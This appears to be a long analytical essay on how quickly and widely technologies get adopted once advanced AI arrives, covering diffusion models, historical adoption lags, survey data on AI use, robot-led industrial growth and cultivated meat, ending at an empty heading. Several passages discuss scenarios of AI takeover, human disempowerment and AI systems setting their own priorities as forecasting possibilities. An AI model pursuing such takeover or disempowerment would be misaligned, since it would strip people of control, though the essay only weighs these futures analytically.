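AI workers look like the hardest technology to refuse. Barnett and colleagues contrast a person using a vacuum cleaner, who can clean one room at a time, and a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms unattended. AI workers also bring benefits sooner than a power station does. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, which gives opponents less time to organise. Drago hopes that tools which assist people will remain competitive, but his claim that they were more useful than autonomous agents was truer of the agents of 2025 than of today's. A country could still reserve particular jobs for humans, such as judge or priest, since this would barely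 slow its economy.

A country that refuses geoengineering still gets the cooling if another country goes ahead, so refusal works only if every capable country refuses. Whether geoengineering is used therefore depends much more on the most willing of the capable governments than on average world opinion. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly see the technology as a source of strategic advantage. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports the more reassuring finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. However, that finding concerns today's costs and capabilities, and AI could lower the costs and give more actors the capabilities.

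A drug that slows ageing would not give any army a quick victory, so Barnett and colleagues' military argument hardly applies. But almost every voter would eventually want the drug, and the people harmed by a delay would know it, as AIDS activists did in 1988. The drug would also be much easier to hide from inspectors than a nuclear power station, because a traveller could carry a year's supply of pills in a coat pocket. The four questions leave out how easily people can evade a ban, which may matter as much as the rest for small, personal products. A government that distrusted the drug could probably delay it for some years while regulators waited for evidence, but keeping it from people permanently would be much harder.

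## How long adoption takes and whether AI shortens it

Low adoption today is weak evidence about eventual adoption. If a government delays a new drug for ten years, sales in the fifth year are the same as if it had banned the drug permanently. A forecaster therefore needs two separate estimates. The *adoption ceiling* is the share of possible users who would ever take up a technology, given unlimited time. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its widespread use. AI could shorten the lag a great deal without changing the ceiling.

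### A model of "not yet" and "never"

In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, published an equation for forecasting the sales of new household goods. In the Bass model, the share of possible users who have adopted a technology after *t* years is *m* × F(t), where

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

Here *m* is the adoption ceiling and *F(t)* is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted. People adopt independently, after seeing an advertisement or thinking the matter over, at the rate *p*. They also copy others, and *q* measures how strongly. Eventual adopters who are still waiting adopt at a rate of *p + qF* per year. If *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38, that rate is 3% a year at the start, when there is nobody to copy, and 22% a year once half of the eventual adopters have adopted. The result is an S-shaped curve like the ones Griliches fitted to hybrid maize.

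Marketing textbooks often give 0.03 and 0.38 as typical values. These come from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which combined 213 applications of such models. The table uses these values and assumes that only 40% of possible users would ever want the product.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rates, 40% ceiling | 13% | 33% | 40% |
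| AI doubles p and q | 33% | just under 40% | 40% |
| AI doubles the ceiling instead | 26% | 65% | 80% |

Doubling both rates halves the time needed to reach each level of adoption, so the product reaches in five years the level it would otherwise have reached in ten. But adoption never passes 40%, so a prediction that most possible users would adopt the product would be wrong however much AI sped up adoption. With the higher ceiling, adoption is lower after five years but passes 50% in the eighth year.

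AI might raise p by telling each household which products would suit it, and q by collecting and sharing the experiences of early users. Imitation matters more in this example, since doubling q alone raises the five-year figure to 26%, while doubling p alone raises it to 21%. But people often wait to see others' results before copying them. A farmer in the 1930s could judge a neighbour's hybrid maize only once a year, at harvest, and AI could have spread the news faster but not shortened the growing season.

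Fitting the curve to early sales often gives a poor estimate of the ceiling. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, a study of twelve innovations, shows that the estimated ceiling tends to be close to the level adoption has already reached, and that the estimates change systematically as later data come in. A forecaster with five years of sales therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether a product is unpopular or still early in its adoption. The ceiling has to be estimated from other evidence, such as the product's price, the trouble it causes its users and the laws that could stop its adoption.

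The basic model also treats the ceiling as fixed, although it may rise as prices fall and drop when a better product appears. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) reviews extensions that include prices and successive generations of a product. These extensions are more realistic, but they require estimating more numbers from the same few years of data.

### Two centuries of lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. This lag, inferred from the shape of each country's adoption curve, covers only the time until the technology arrives in a country, so widespread use comes later.

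*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, has since extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, and 49 for electricity. It was 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G phone networks. The type of technology explains about twice as much of the variation in lags as the country does.

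Across the whole sample, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention. If that trend continued, the typical lag for a technology invented in 2030 would be about seven and a half years. That figure, rather than 45 years, is the right baseline for any claim that AI will speed up adoption, because lags were already falling long before AI could have had much effect on them.

Some of the fall may not be real, though. The new data end in 2023, so the average omits later adopters, such as a country that gets its first 4G network in 2035, after a 26-year lag. For phone networks, the data also cover everyone a signal reaches, whether or not they own a phone, which measures deployment by suppliers more than adoption by users.

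Newer technologies don't always spread quickly. Solar power has an adoption lag of 56 years and electric cars 37, compared with 14 for mobile phones. These figures depend on when the count begins. Fink and colleagues count from a 1973 General Motors prototype for electric cars, but electric taxis were carrying passengers in London and New York in 1897.

Once a technology has arrived, countries also differ in how much they use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Until about 1990, the gap was wider for newer inventions, and only the mobile networks introduced since then have reversed that pattern. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will spread new products worldwide within a few years could still greatly overestimate how much they are used.

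### Factories that had to be rebuilt

The best-known explanation for a long lag comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David's account of how American factories adopted electricity. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Manufacturers did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s.

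In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, and owners built factories several floors high to keep the shafts short. When owners first bought electric motors, many just replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

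The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up light single-storey buildings and switch off one machine without stopping the rest. They needed architects and managers who understood the new buildings and layouts, and many saw no reason to abandon steam-powered factories that still worked well. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* puts the time from the motor's invention to the transformation of factory production at about 50 years. It also notes that railways at first increased the number of horses in the United States, because horses were needed to carry goods between the station and the farm.

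AI could have shortened part of this. A good AI engineer in 1885 might have immediately proposed giving each machine its own motor, and drawn the plans for every factory in the country in a week. But if factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, about a quarter will be new after ten years. Owners will scrap a sound building sooner only if the new design saves enough to pay for it, so the speed of adoption depends on the size of the improvement as well as how quickly someone thinks of it.

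### Who sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as a model for AI. They argue that however fast developers improve AI, its effects will arrive only as fast as people learn to use it and institutions reorganise around it. Restating the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that individuals change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, whereas changes to laws and organisations often require many people to act together and may stall for decades. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

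Narayanan and Kapoor apply their claim to AI that improves itself, too. Many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. If a hospital must test a diagnostic tool on its own patients, making the tool more capable doesn't remove that step. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods several decades old. They attribute this largely to safety concerns. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

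The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast adoption happens. Hospitals had to hold meetings, sign contracts and train staff before they could use a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can simply open a chatbot and type in a treatment plan. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. People can adopt a chatbot without their employer's help, and sometimes against their employer's rules, because it handles many kinds of tasks and works through ordinary language.

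Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these figures mix different uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both sides may be describing the same doctors, since someone who consults ChatGPT about a difficult case twice a year counts as a user in one survey but hardly at all in another.

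The dispute is partly about which adopters matter. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. If one company uses AI to build much better AI, the forecast isn't affected by most law firms being years behind. The group accepts that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms need robots and new factories.

A forecast that most people will use a product depends on the typical user, not the boldest adopters. The boldest adopters set everyone's pace only where the kind of competition Dafoe describes forces others to follow. That competition can bankrupt a manufacturer that ignores a much cheaper process, but it won't bankrupt a family that keeps eating ordinary beef. So Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on habit is usually the better guide for consumer products, while the AI Futures Project's view may be better for weapons or industrial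 processes.

In at least one case, a barrier to adoption disappeared almost overnight. For nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as evidence of slow diffusion. They also report that use of the thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which picked the type of model automatically. Users didn't have to learn anything or change their habits, because the company had stopped asking them to choose.

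### How far AI itself has spread

Data from late 2026 on the adoption of AI itself partly support both sides. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of American adults have tried generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% use it daily. The survey comes from a technology trade group, which has an interest in high numbers. But Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* also shows wide use. In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work. Generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to reach about 44% of workers.

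Regular use is lower, though survey estimates vary. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) reports a Gallup study in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly.

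The share of working hours is far smaller. In the Harvard figures, workers used generative AI during 5.3% of their hours in August 2026 and saved 2.1% of their hours by using it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives higher figures from the same tracker for May, when 45.2% of workers used it, during 6.3% of all hours. The drop by August may reflect summer holidays or who happened to answer, and one quarter is too short a period to show that use has peaked.

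These surveys allow a rough test of whether better AI leads directly to more use. Between 2024 and mid-2026, AI models became able to complete much longer software tasks. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. Workers used AI more, but their answers imply that an hour of use saved them no more time than before, about 23 minutes at the start and 21 at the end. Later users may have jobs that suit AI less well, and people are not very good at estimating the time they save.

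*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In most occupations, and for most tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so many people do without it while colleagues use it for the same task. Published scores of how well AI could do various tasks explain 5% to 53% of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use it less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with more freedom over how they work use it more than predicted. This would be expected if permission and incentives matter as well as ability, as they did for the football cutters in Sialkot.

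Estimates of adoption by firms depend even more on the question asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. All three figures can be true, partly because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. A chart by Willison in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) shows that by October 2026 the adoption rate was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. Across American businesses of all sizes, the rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the 11 months to early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

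Few firms had seen much effect from AI by early 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effect on American productivity to be small so far, and think most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

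This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between trying a technology and reorganising work around it. But hours of use are a poor measure of what the AI Futures Project is forecasting. The group points out that a government official could take a national tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. An AI agent that works all night also adds nothing to a worker's hours of use, so the measure will become less informative as agents take over whole tasks. And because the surveys average over everyone, they show slow change in the typical workplace but reveal little about the most advanced ones. The group expects the largest effects inside AI companies, where Carollo and colleagues note that coding tools already speed up research.

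### When a programme decides for everyone

Breast cancer screening is a useful case because patients don't choose the technology. In many European countries a public programme invites women for screening, and two radiologists read each image. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI software scored each image and radiologists used the score when reading it. Most images needed only one radiologist, and interim results showed a 44% cut in the number of readings.

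Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* in January. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. To count those cancers, the researchers had to wait about two years after each woman's screening. The first women joined in 2021, so the software was at least four years old when the results came out.

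A health service therefore has to choose between the old version, which researchers have tested thoroughly, and a newer one that is probably better but lacks the same evidence. It may also want results from its own population. In 2025 the British government announced a trial with almost 700,000 women before deciding whether to use AI throughout its national programme.

The Bass model describes this kind of adoption badly, because one decision by a national programme can affect millions of women at once. Adoption may stay near zero for years and then jump. Adoption figures can also combine different kinds of use. Kent Applied's figures show that 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI by early October 2026, but a clinic that uses it only to write letters counts the same as one that uses it to find tumours.

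### Robots that build robots

Even when everyone wants a product, someone has to build the factories for it. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects AI to make this enormously faster. *The industrial explosion* describes a process in which AI first directs human workers, for example by telling each one through a headset what to do next. It estimates that this might make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as well run, while people who had lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold before robots do most of the work.

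Robots could then build more robots, which would build still more. Suppose $100 of machines, working without people, can make another $100 of machines in a year, after covering the cost of materials and repairs. An owner who reinvests everything has $200 of machines after one year, $400 after two and over $100,000 after ten. This can't happen today because somebody has to operate the extra machines, and the number of workers grows slowly.

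AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast physical output could grow. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more of the same. It concludes that if labour were free, output could double about once a year instead of every few decades. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a physicist who has worked on such estimates gets the same result even after allowing for heavy regulation.

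Growth at that rate would remove the obstacle that delayed electric factories. If the stock of buildings and machines doubles every year, what existed at the start is about 3% of the total after five years. Nobody would need to wait for old factories to wear out, since almost all production would be in new ones. For the same reason, the physicist expects such an economy to rely on cheap, disposable infrastructure.

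Robot production is still growing much more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that output doubles about every three years on average across types of robot. Humanoid robots need precision reducers, gearboxes that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately. The current supply of these is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times current output but only one for about every 7,000 workers in the world. A thirtyfold increase takes almost five doublings, or about 15 years at the recent average rate and five if output doubles every year.

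Epoch AI expects manufacturers to meet demand by making more reducers, so the shortage is probably temporary. It is more concerned that output can't rise far above current trends until new factories open. The input-output estimate describes a fully automated economy that is already running. The slowest stage may be building that economy, while people still pour the concrete and existing suppliers still make the parts. A forecast for ten years after transformative AI could differ greatly depending on whether that stage takes two years or eight.

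Waste heat sets an upper limit on growth. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year along with output, in ten years it would reach roughly 20,000 terawatts, a sixth of the absorbed sunlight, and the waste heat would make the planet unbearably hot. More efficient machines or moving industry into space could postpone this. But ten doublings would be enough to build factories for almost any product people wanted, so this limit matters little for most forecasts of adoption.

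Faster construction doesn't by itself increase the share of people who eventually adopt a product. If only 40% of people want it, robots can build enough factories to supply them within a year, but building more won't raise adoption further. Planning rules and local opposition could also slow construction, though Forethought's guest argues that competition makes such restraint unstable, and a rival's output, if it doubled every year, would reach eight times its starting level after three years.

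## Whether past behaviour is a guide when AI changes who decides

In nearly all the cases so far, the people who turned down a technology were acting within institutions that people ran. A cutter in Sialkot hid what a new tool could do, for example, and a German chancellor closed working reactors. After transformative AI, software may do the shopping, manage the factory and advise or even replace the minister. If so, the record of what people did could be a poor guide to what happens next. This objection goes further than the claim that AI will speed up adoption, because new decision-makers could change the adoption ceiling, which speed alone would not.

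*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* argues from history by asking what has ever gone from everywhere to nowhere in ten years. Photographic film came close after 2000, because millions of people separately decided they preferred digital cameras. A product could vanish much faster if a few AI systems did everyone's shopping.

### Shoppers and firms that are not human

In late 2026, people usually still approve what AI buys for them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes services from Amazon and Meta that can find a product and complete the purchase once the customer agrees. Amazon's service can do this for tens of millions of products that other companies sell.

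Letting AI make the choice changes which products sell. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three AI models the same eight fitness watches and told them to pick one for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Allouah and colleagues then fitted a logit model, the kind McFadden used to forecast demand for BART, and found that sensitivity to price and customer ratings varied sharply between AI models. A household's Δv and α would therefore depend partly on which assistant it used. Market shares in the experiment also shifted substantially when Google replaced a preview of Gemini with the official release. A software update could change what millions of households use at once, as a decision by a national screening programme can.

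These models date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's, and the imaginary customer had expressed no preferences. Newer models made fewer obvious mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of several identical items, but more capable models could still favour different products, since a request for "a good watch" has no single right answer. An assistant that had years of experience with one user would presumably follow that user's habits more closely, and so preserve old tastes.

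Whether AI recommends or decides can also matter. In a mathematical model by Guo and colleagues, the AI has exact information on how much each buyer values quality. When it offers a shortlist of the two best products, some buyers focus too much on the price difference, pick the worse one and end up worse off than without AI. They don't make this mistake when the AI chooses for them.

Firms may change even more than shoppers. *Incumbents might be replaced during AI takeoff* applies the business scholar Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, in which an established company's factories, contracts and habits tie it to its old methods. If technology changes quickly enough, a new company can outgrow the established one before it adapts. The post argues that this could happen even in farming, one of the hardest industries for newcomers to enter, once robots make new facilities cheap.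 The owners in Sialkot who wouldn't change how they paid their cutters might then have little effect on adoption, because a rival with no cutters would be making the footballs.

This is a good reason not to assume that adoption will be slow because existing companies are slow. But the newcomers would still need customers, and according to the post, another wave of meat alternatives could fail if demand never appears. The newcomers would also need investors, who might have dozens of other industries to disrupt.

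### Can politics stay the same?

Michael Dickens, in *The future will be weirder than that*, objects to the idea that AI will transform technology and leave everything else unchanged. An AI that can work out the science behind a new product can also run campaigns, write policies and do regulators' work. Even if AI only matched the top 1% of people, he expects close to 100% unemployment and probably the end of the present political system. He therefore sees no obvious way for the political disputes of 2026 to still matter.

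Dickens quotes an illustration by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. A person in England lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so the five centuries feel like five years. In the first year, kings and religions change, but people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. In the fourth, this person sees the first railways, telephones and aeroplanes. A survey in the third year of this person's opinions about candles would have been little use for predicting how people would light their homes in the fifth. Even so, horses are still common months after the first cars appear, or decades in ordinary time.

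One commenter replied that the future would be less predictable than Dickens assumed, pointing out that someone from 1965 would be baffled by a world where powerful computers fit in a pocket but nobody has travelled beyond the Moon. Dickens answered that anyone who thinks AI makes politics too unpredictable to forecast shouldn't be confident about which technical problems it will solve either. This demand for consistency is fair, but it also applies to Dickens. If nobody can describe society after superintelligence, he can't be sure which of today's products it will have abandoned.

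*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (Kulveit, 2026) makes a similar complaint about economists, whose models usually assume that only people consume, that people's preferences are fairly stable and that someone enforces property rights. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what the child wants, often just by explaining the consequences or offering something new. If he is right, forecasters can't treat people's preferences as fixed, because AI may change them.

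Kulveit also gives a numerical warning about forecasts that depend on many assumptions. Suppose a forecast depends on ten independent assumptions, each of which has a 60% chance of being right and would reverse the conclusion if it were wrong. All ten are right only 0.6% of the time. But because two reversals cancel out, the conclusion is right almost exactly half the time, which is no better than chance.

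### Rules and traditions that could last

Some laws already reserve decisions for people. The Delaware Code requires every company director to be "a natural person", and most of the largest American companies are incorporated there. A 2026 bill in the Missouri Senate would go further by barring AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. It would also bar them from owning property, according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026). Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes a similar bill in Ohio. The Ohio bill's sponsor wants courts to blame the person responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

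Such rules can last for decades, especially if people's jobs depend on them. But a rule about who signs a decision doesn't determine who makes it. A director who approves 500 AI recommendations a day satisfies Delaware's requirement without deciding very much. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to push firms toward this, because those that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. A rule that an official must personally read the evidence on each new product would have more effect, since it would limit how many products the agency could approve in a year. A ban on AIs owning property might matter even more, because an AI that can't own anything can't become a customer in its own right, and any money it spends belongs to a person or a company.

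Even if the rules change, people's tastes could persist, and AI may help preserve them. One AI safety researcher imagines a Christian homeschooling group that still teaches in the year 3000 that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old. Today, parents who want to shield their children from the wider culture have to check every book and film, and the children may later struggle to find good jobs. AI could write thousands of exciting novels that share the family's values, and teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution. If nobody needs a job, isolation disadvantages the children much less. If medicine also stops people dying of old age, the elders who made the group's rules may never hand over control to a younger generation.

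The researcher also expects AI to make the outside world more frightening, with entertainment and propaganda that are extremely good at capturing attention. Parents would then have better reasons to withdraw. Many of his friends think people would give up such beliefs if they reflected carefully. He replies that most people don't want to reflect that way. A believer whose AI disputed their faith would probably switch to another AI.

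For this scenario, the researcher assumes that AI doesn't take over, that power stays spread among many people, that everyone receives an income and that governments don't decide what AI may teach. The scenario also concerns only a minority of people. If 2% of people refuse a product on principle, that alone lowers the adoption ceiling by only two percentage points.

Tastes would prevent widespread adoption only if ordinary shoppers felt strongly about the old product or practice. Few people felt that way about photographic film, but many do about food or how to bring up children. A forecaster should also ask who pays for the AI. If users pay for assistants that please them, the assistants will probably protect their tastes, but a company that earns its money from sellers has a reason to change those tastes.

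### Whether human customers still matter

Some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum expect questions about human tastes to become irrelevant. One wrote that people in AI safety were generally resigned to biological humans disappearing after transformative AI, even in the best scenarios. When someone else in the field disagreed, the commenter accepted the milder view that some humans would survive but have little influence on events, like the Amish today. The Amish are an awkward example of a group with little influence, however, because their population doubles about every 20 years.

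The same commenter gave the example of a company that wants to mine Venus. It could make the whole planet habitable for human miners, or it could send robots that tolerate the heat and think faster than people. It would obviously send the robots, which don't need food, clothes or medicine. On this view, an economy could spread across the solar system without creating any new demand for those goods.

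The commenter also thought the argument could fail, because rules might force mining companies to send people to other planets, much as American ports have had to pay dock workers to do nothing after machines took over their jobs. But when shipping containers were replacing dockers in New York in the 1960s, their union won a guaranteed annual income for its members, and the port adopted containers anyway. This is better evidence that people can keep an income after losing their work than that they can keep the work. A similar agreement about Venus would more likely pay people to stay on Earth than require companies to send them.

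Such agreements would matter a great deal, because most people have money to spend only while employers need their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) finds, in a model of AGI, that labour's share of GDP falls towards zero as computing power grows. Wages settle above zero, at the value of the computing power that could do the same work, but the rest of the economy grows far larger than total wages.

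Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. The researchers compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

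Human demand for ordinary products could survive the first outcome. Suppose the economy grows 100 times larger while household spending grows fivefold. Consumers' share of the economy would fall from 70% to 3.5%, but people would still buy nearly all the toothpaste and have five times as much to spend. Their tastes would matter as much as before for products that only people use, but very little for electricity or steel, which machines also need. What people will adopt would stop being a meaningful question only if hardly any people were left or they were too poor to choose.

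### Who directs the AI

Before anyone can adopt a new product, someone has to direct AI to develop it. If powerful AI is cheap and open to everyone, a small charity can put thousands of AI agents to work on a problem nobody else cares about. If a few companies or governments control it, the same problem has to compete for AI with cancer research, national defence and whatever makes the most money.

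Suppose each organisation with access to powerful AI independently has a 1% chance of choosing to work on a particular technology. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% if there are five organisations and over 99.9% if there are 1,000. Real organisations influence one another, so the difference would be smaller in practice. One commenter expects a rich enthusiast to pay for cultivated meat research, which is plausible because research may need only one generous backer.

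Concentration of power is a serious possibility. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces workers will give society less reason to care about people and make existing powers "more effective and entrenched". Today's institutions might therefore survive but respond much less to what most people want.

Who has access to AI also affects adoption after the research is finished. If everyone has access, the makers of an old product can use AI to defend it as skilfully as newcomers use AI to compete with it. A single authority that controlled AI could adopt a technology for everyone, as a city's waterworks does with chlorine, or keep it from everyone. A forecaster could then learn little about the outcome from the average person's tastes.

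If AI systems set their own priorities, the forecaster would have to study their values instead of past behaviour. Dickens suggests doing this by assuming that the first superintelligence governs the world according to a written constitution. The forecaster could then ignore lobbying and regulation and just analyse the text. Dickens thinks this future is unlikely, but more likely than one in which AI transforms technology and politics stays the same.

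### Averaging over different futures

A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of future will arrive can still produce a single figure, by estimating the chance of adoption in each and taking a weighted average:

P(adopted) = Σ P(world) × P(adopted | world)

The symbol Σ means "add up the results for every kind of world". The worlds must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. The table gives invented figures for a consumer product that already exists.

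| Kind of world | Probability | Chance that most people adopt the product | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's institutions persist | 50% | 30% | 15 points |
| AIs decide, but people still consume | 30% | 60% | 18 points |
| Human demand no longer matters | 20% | Question lapses | 0 points |
| All worlds | 100% | | 33% |

The total chance of adoption is 33%. Human consumers remain in 80% of these futures, so the chance of adoption given that they remain is 33 divided by 80, or 41%. Two forecasters who agree on every number in the table could therefore publish forecasts eight points apart, depending on which figure each reports.

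Someone who cares mainly about ending the harm done by an older product might want a third figure, the probability that the harm ends. If nobody makes the older product for another purpose once human demand has gone, the harm also ends in the remaining 20% of futures. This brings the total to 53%, assuming that widespread adoption is enough to end the harm in the other futures.

The two figures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the forecaster moves 20 percentage points of probability from the world where institutions persist to the one where human demand no longer matters. The overall chance of adoption falls from 33% to 27%, but the chance given that human consumers remain rises from 41% to 45%.

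The table also shows roughly how much history should count. The studies of farmers, factories and governments mostly inform the 30% estimate for a world where institutions persist. A ten-point error in that estimate changes the overall forecast by five points, but by only half a point for someone who gives such a world a 5% chance. History may still help a little in the world where AIs decide, since an assistant that serves people has to work with the tastes they already have.

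The probabilities a forecaster assigns to the different worlds should also be consistent with their reasons for expecting the product to exist. If they are sure AI will develop it because AI will be enormously powerful, they should also think it more likely that AI will have transformed governments and firms. The date matters too, because today's institutions are much more likely to survive for five years after transformative AI than for 50.

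People who fund campaigns may still want to focus on futures where institutions persist. In a reply to *The future will be weirder than that*, one commenter argued that if AI companies replace governments, campaigners today can probably do little about the result, so most of their influence lies in more ordinary futures. This is a sensible way to choose projects, but it doesn't make those futures more likely. A funder who plans for them can use the 30% estimate, as long as nobody mistakes it for the overall chance of adoption.

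## Cultivated meat as a worked case

Forecasters have made more numerical estimates about cultivated meat than about any other technology that advanced AI might deliver. A small industry already makes and sells it, so forecasters can check part of their reasoning against real costs, laws and customers.

### How producers make it and what it costs

Producers take a small sample of cells from an animal and grow them in steel tanks called *bioreactors*. The cells live in a *growth medium*, a liquid that supplies sugar, amino acids and *growth factors*, the proteins that signal cells to divide. Ordinary animal cells stop after about 50 divisions, so companies look for *cell lines* that divide indefinitely. The harvest is a wet mass of cells, which is suitable for nuggets. A steak also needs a *scaffold*, a structure on which muscle and fat can grow in the right places.

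Animal cells are hard to grow this way. *Cultivating hope*, an EA Forum analysis that feeds cost studies into a model of demand, notes that animal cells divide only once every one or two days, while bacteria can divide every 20 minutes. Animal cells also have no cell wall, so stirring can damage them. The medium suits bacteria just as well, and a few that get in can ruin a tank.

Mark Post's team at Maastricht University unveiled the first cultivated burger in 2013, at a cost of €250,000. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, reports that Post's company, Mosa Meat, has since cut its costs by a factor of 100,000, which he calculates brings them to about €8 a pound. Another company, Wildtype, spends under $10 a pound on the inputs for its salmon. Friedrich founded the Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternatives to animal meat,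 and the figures come from companies that need investors.

Published cost studies are less optimistic. In 2021 the engineer David Humbird estimated a cost of $37 per kilogram if the industry made 100 million kilograms a year. Even his best case assumed that growth medium would cost $1 a litre, but in 2024 researchers working with the company Believer Meats reported making it for $0.63. *Cultivating hope* compares such studies and estimates a cost of about $25 per kilogram, or two to four times that of ordinary meat. According to Rethink Priorities, Believer Meats built a plant that could make 12,000 tonnes a year, but despite its cheap medium it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, allegedly owing its builders $34 million.

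If "developed" only means that a working version exists at some price, Post's team developed cultivated meat in 2013. The 80% chance that Bentham's Bulldog gave must refer to something harder, such as meat that is cheap and varied enough to replace what farms sell. The critic who accepted that figure pointed out that nobody has a workable plan for making all the animal products people eat. Forecasters need to define "developed" early, because any uncertainty about price that they leave out of the first estimate has to go into the second.

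### Approvals, bans and money

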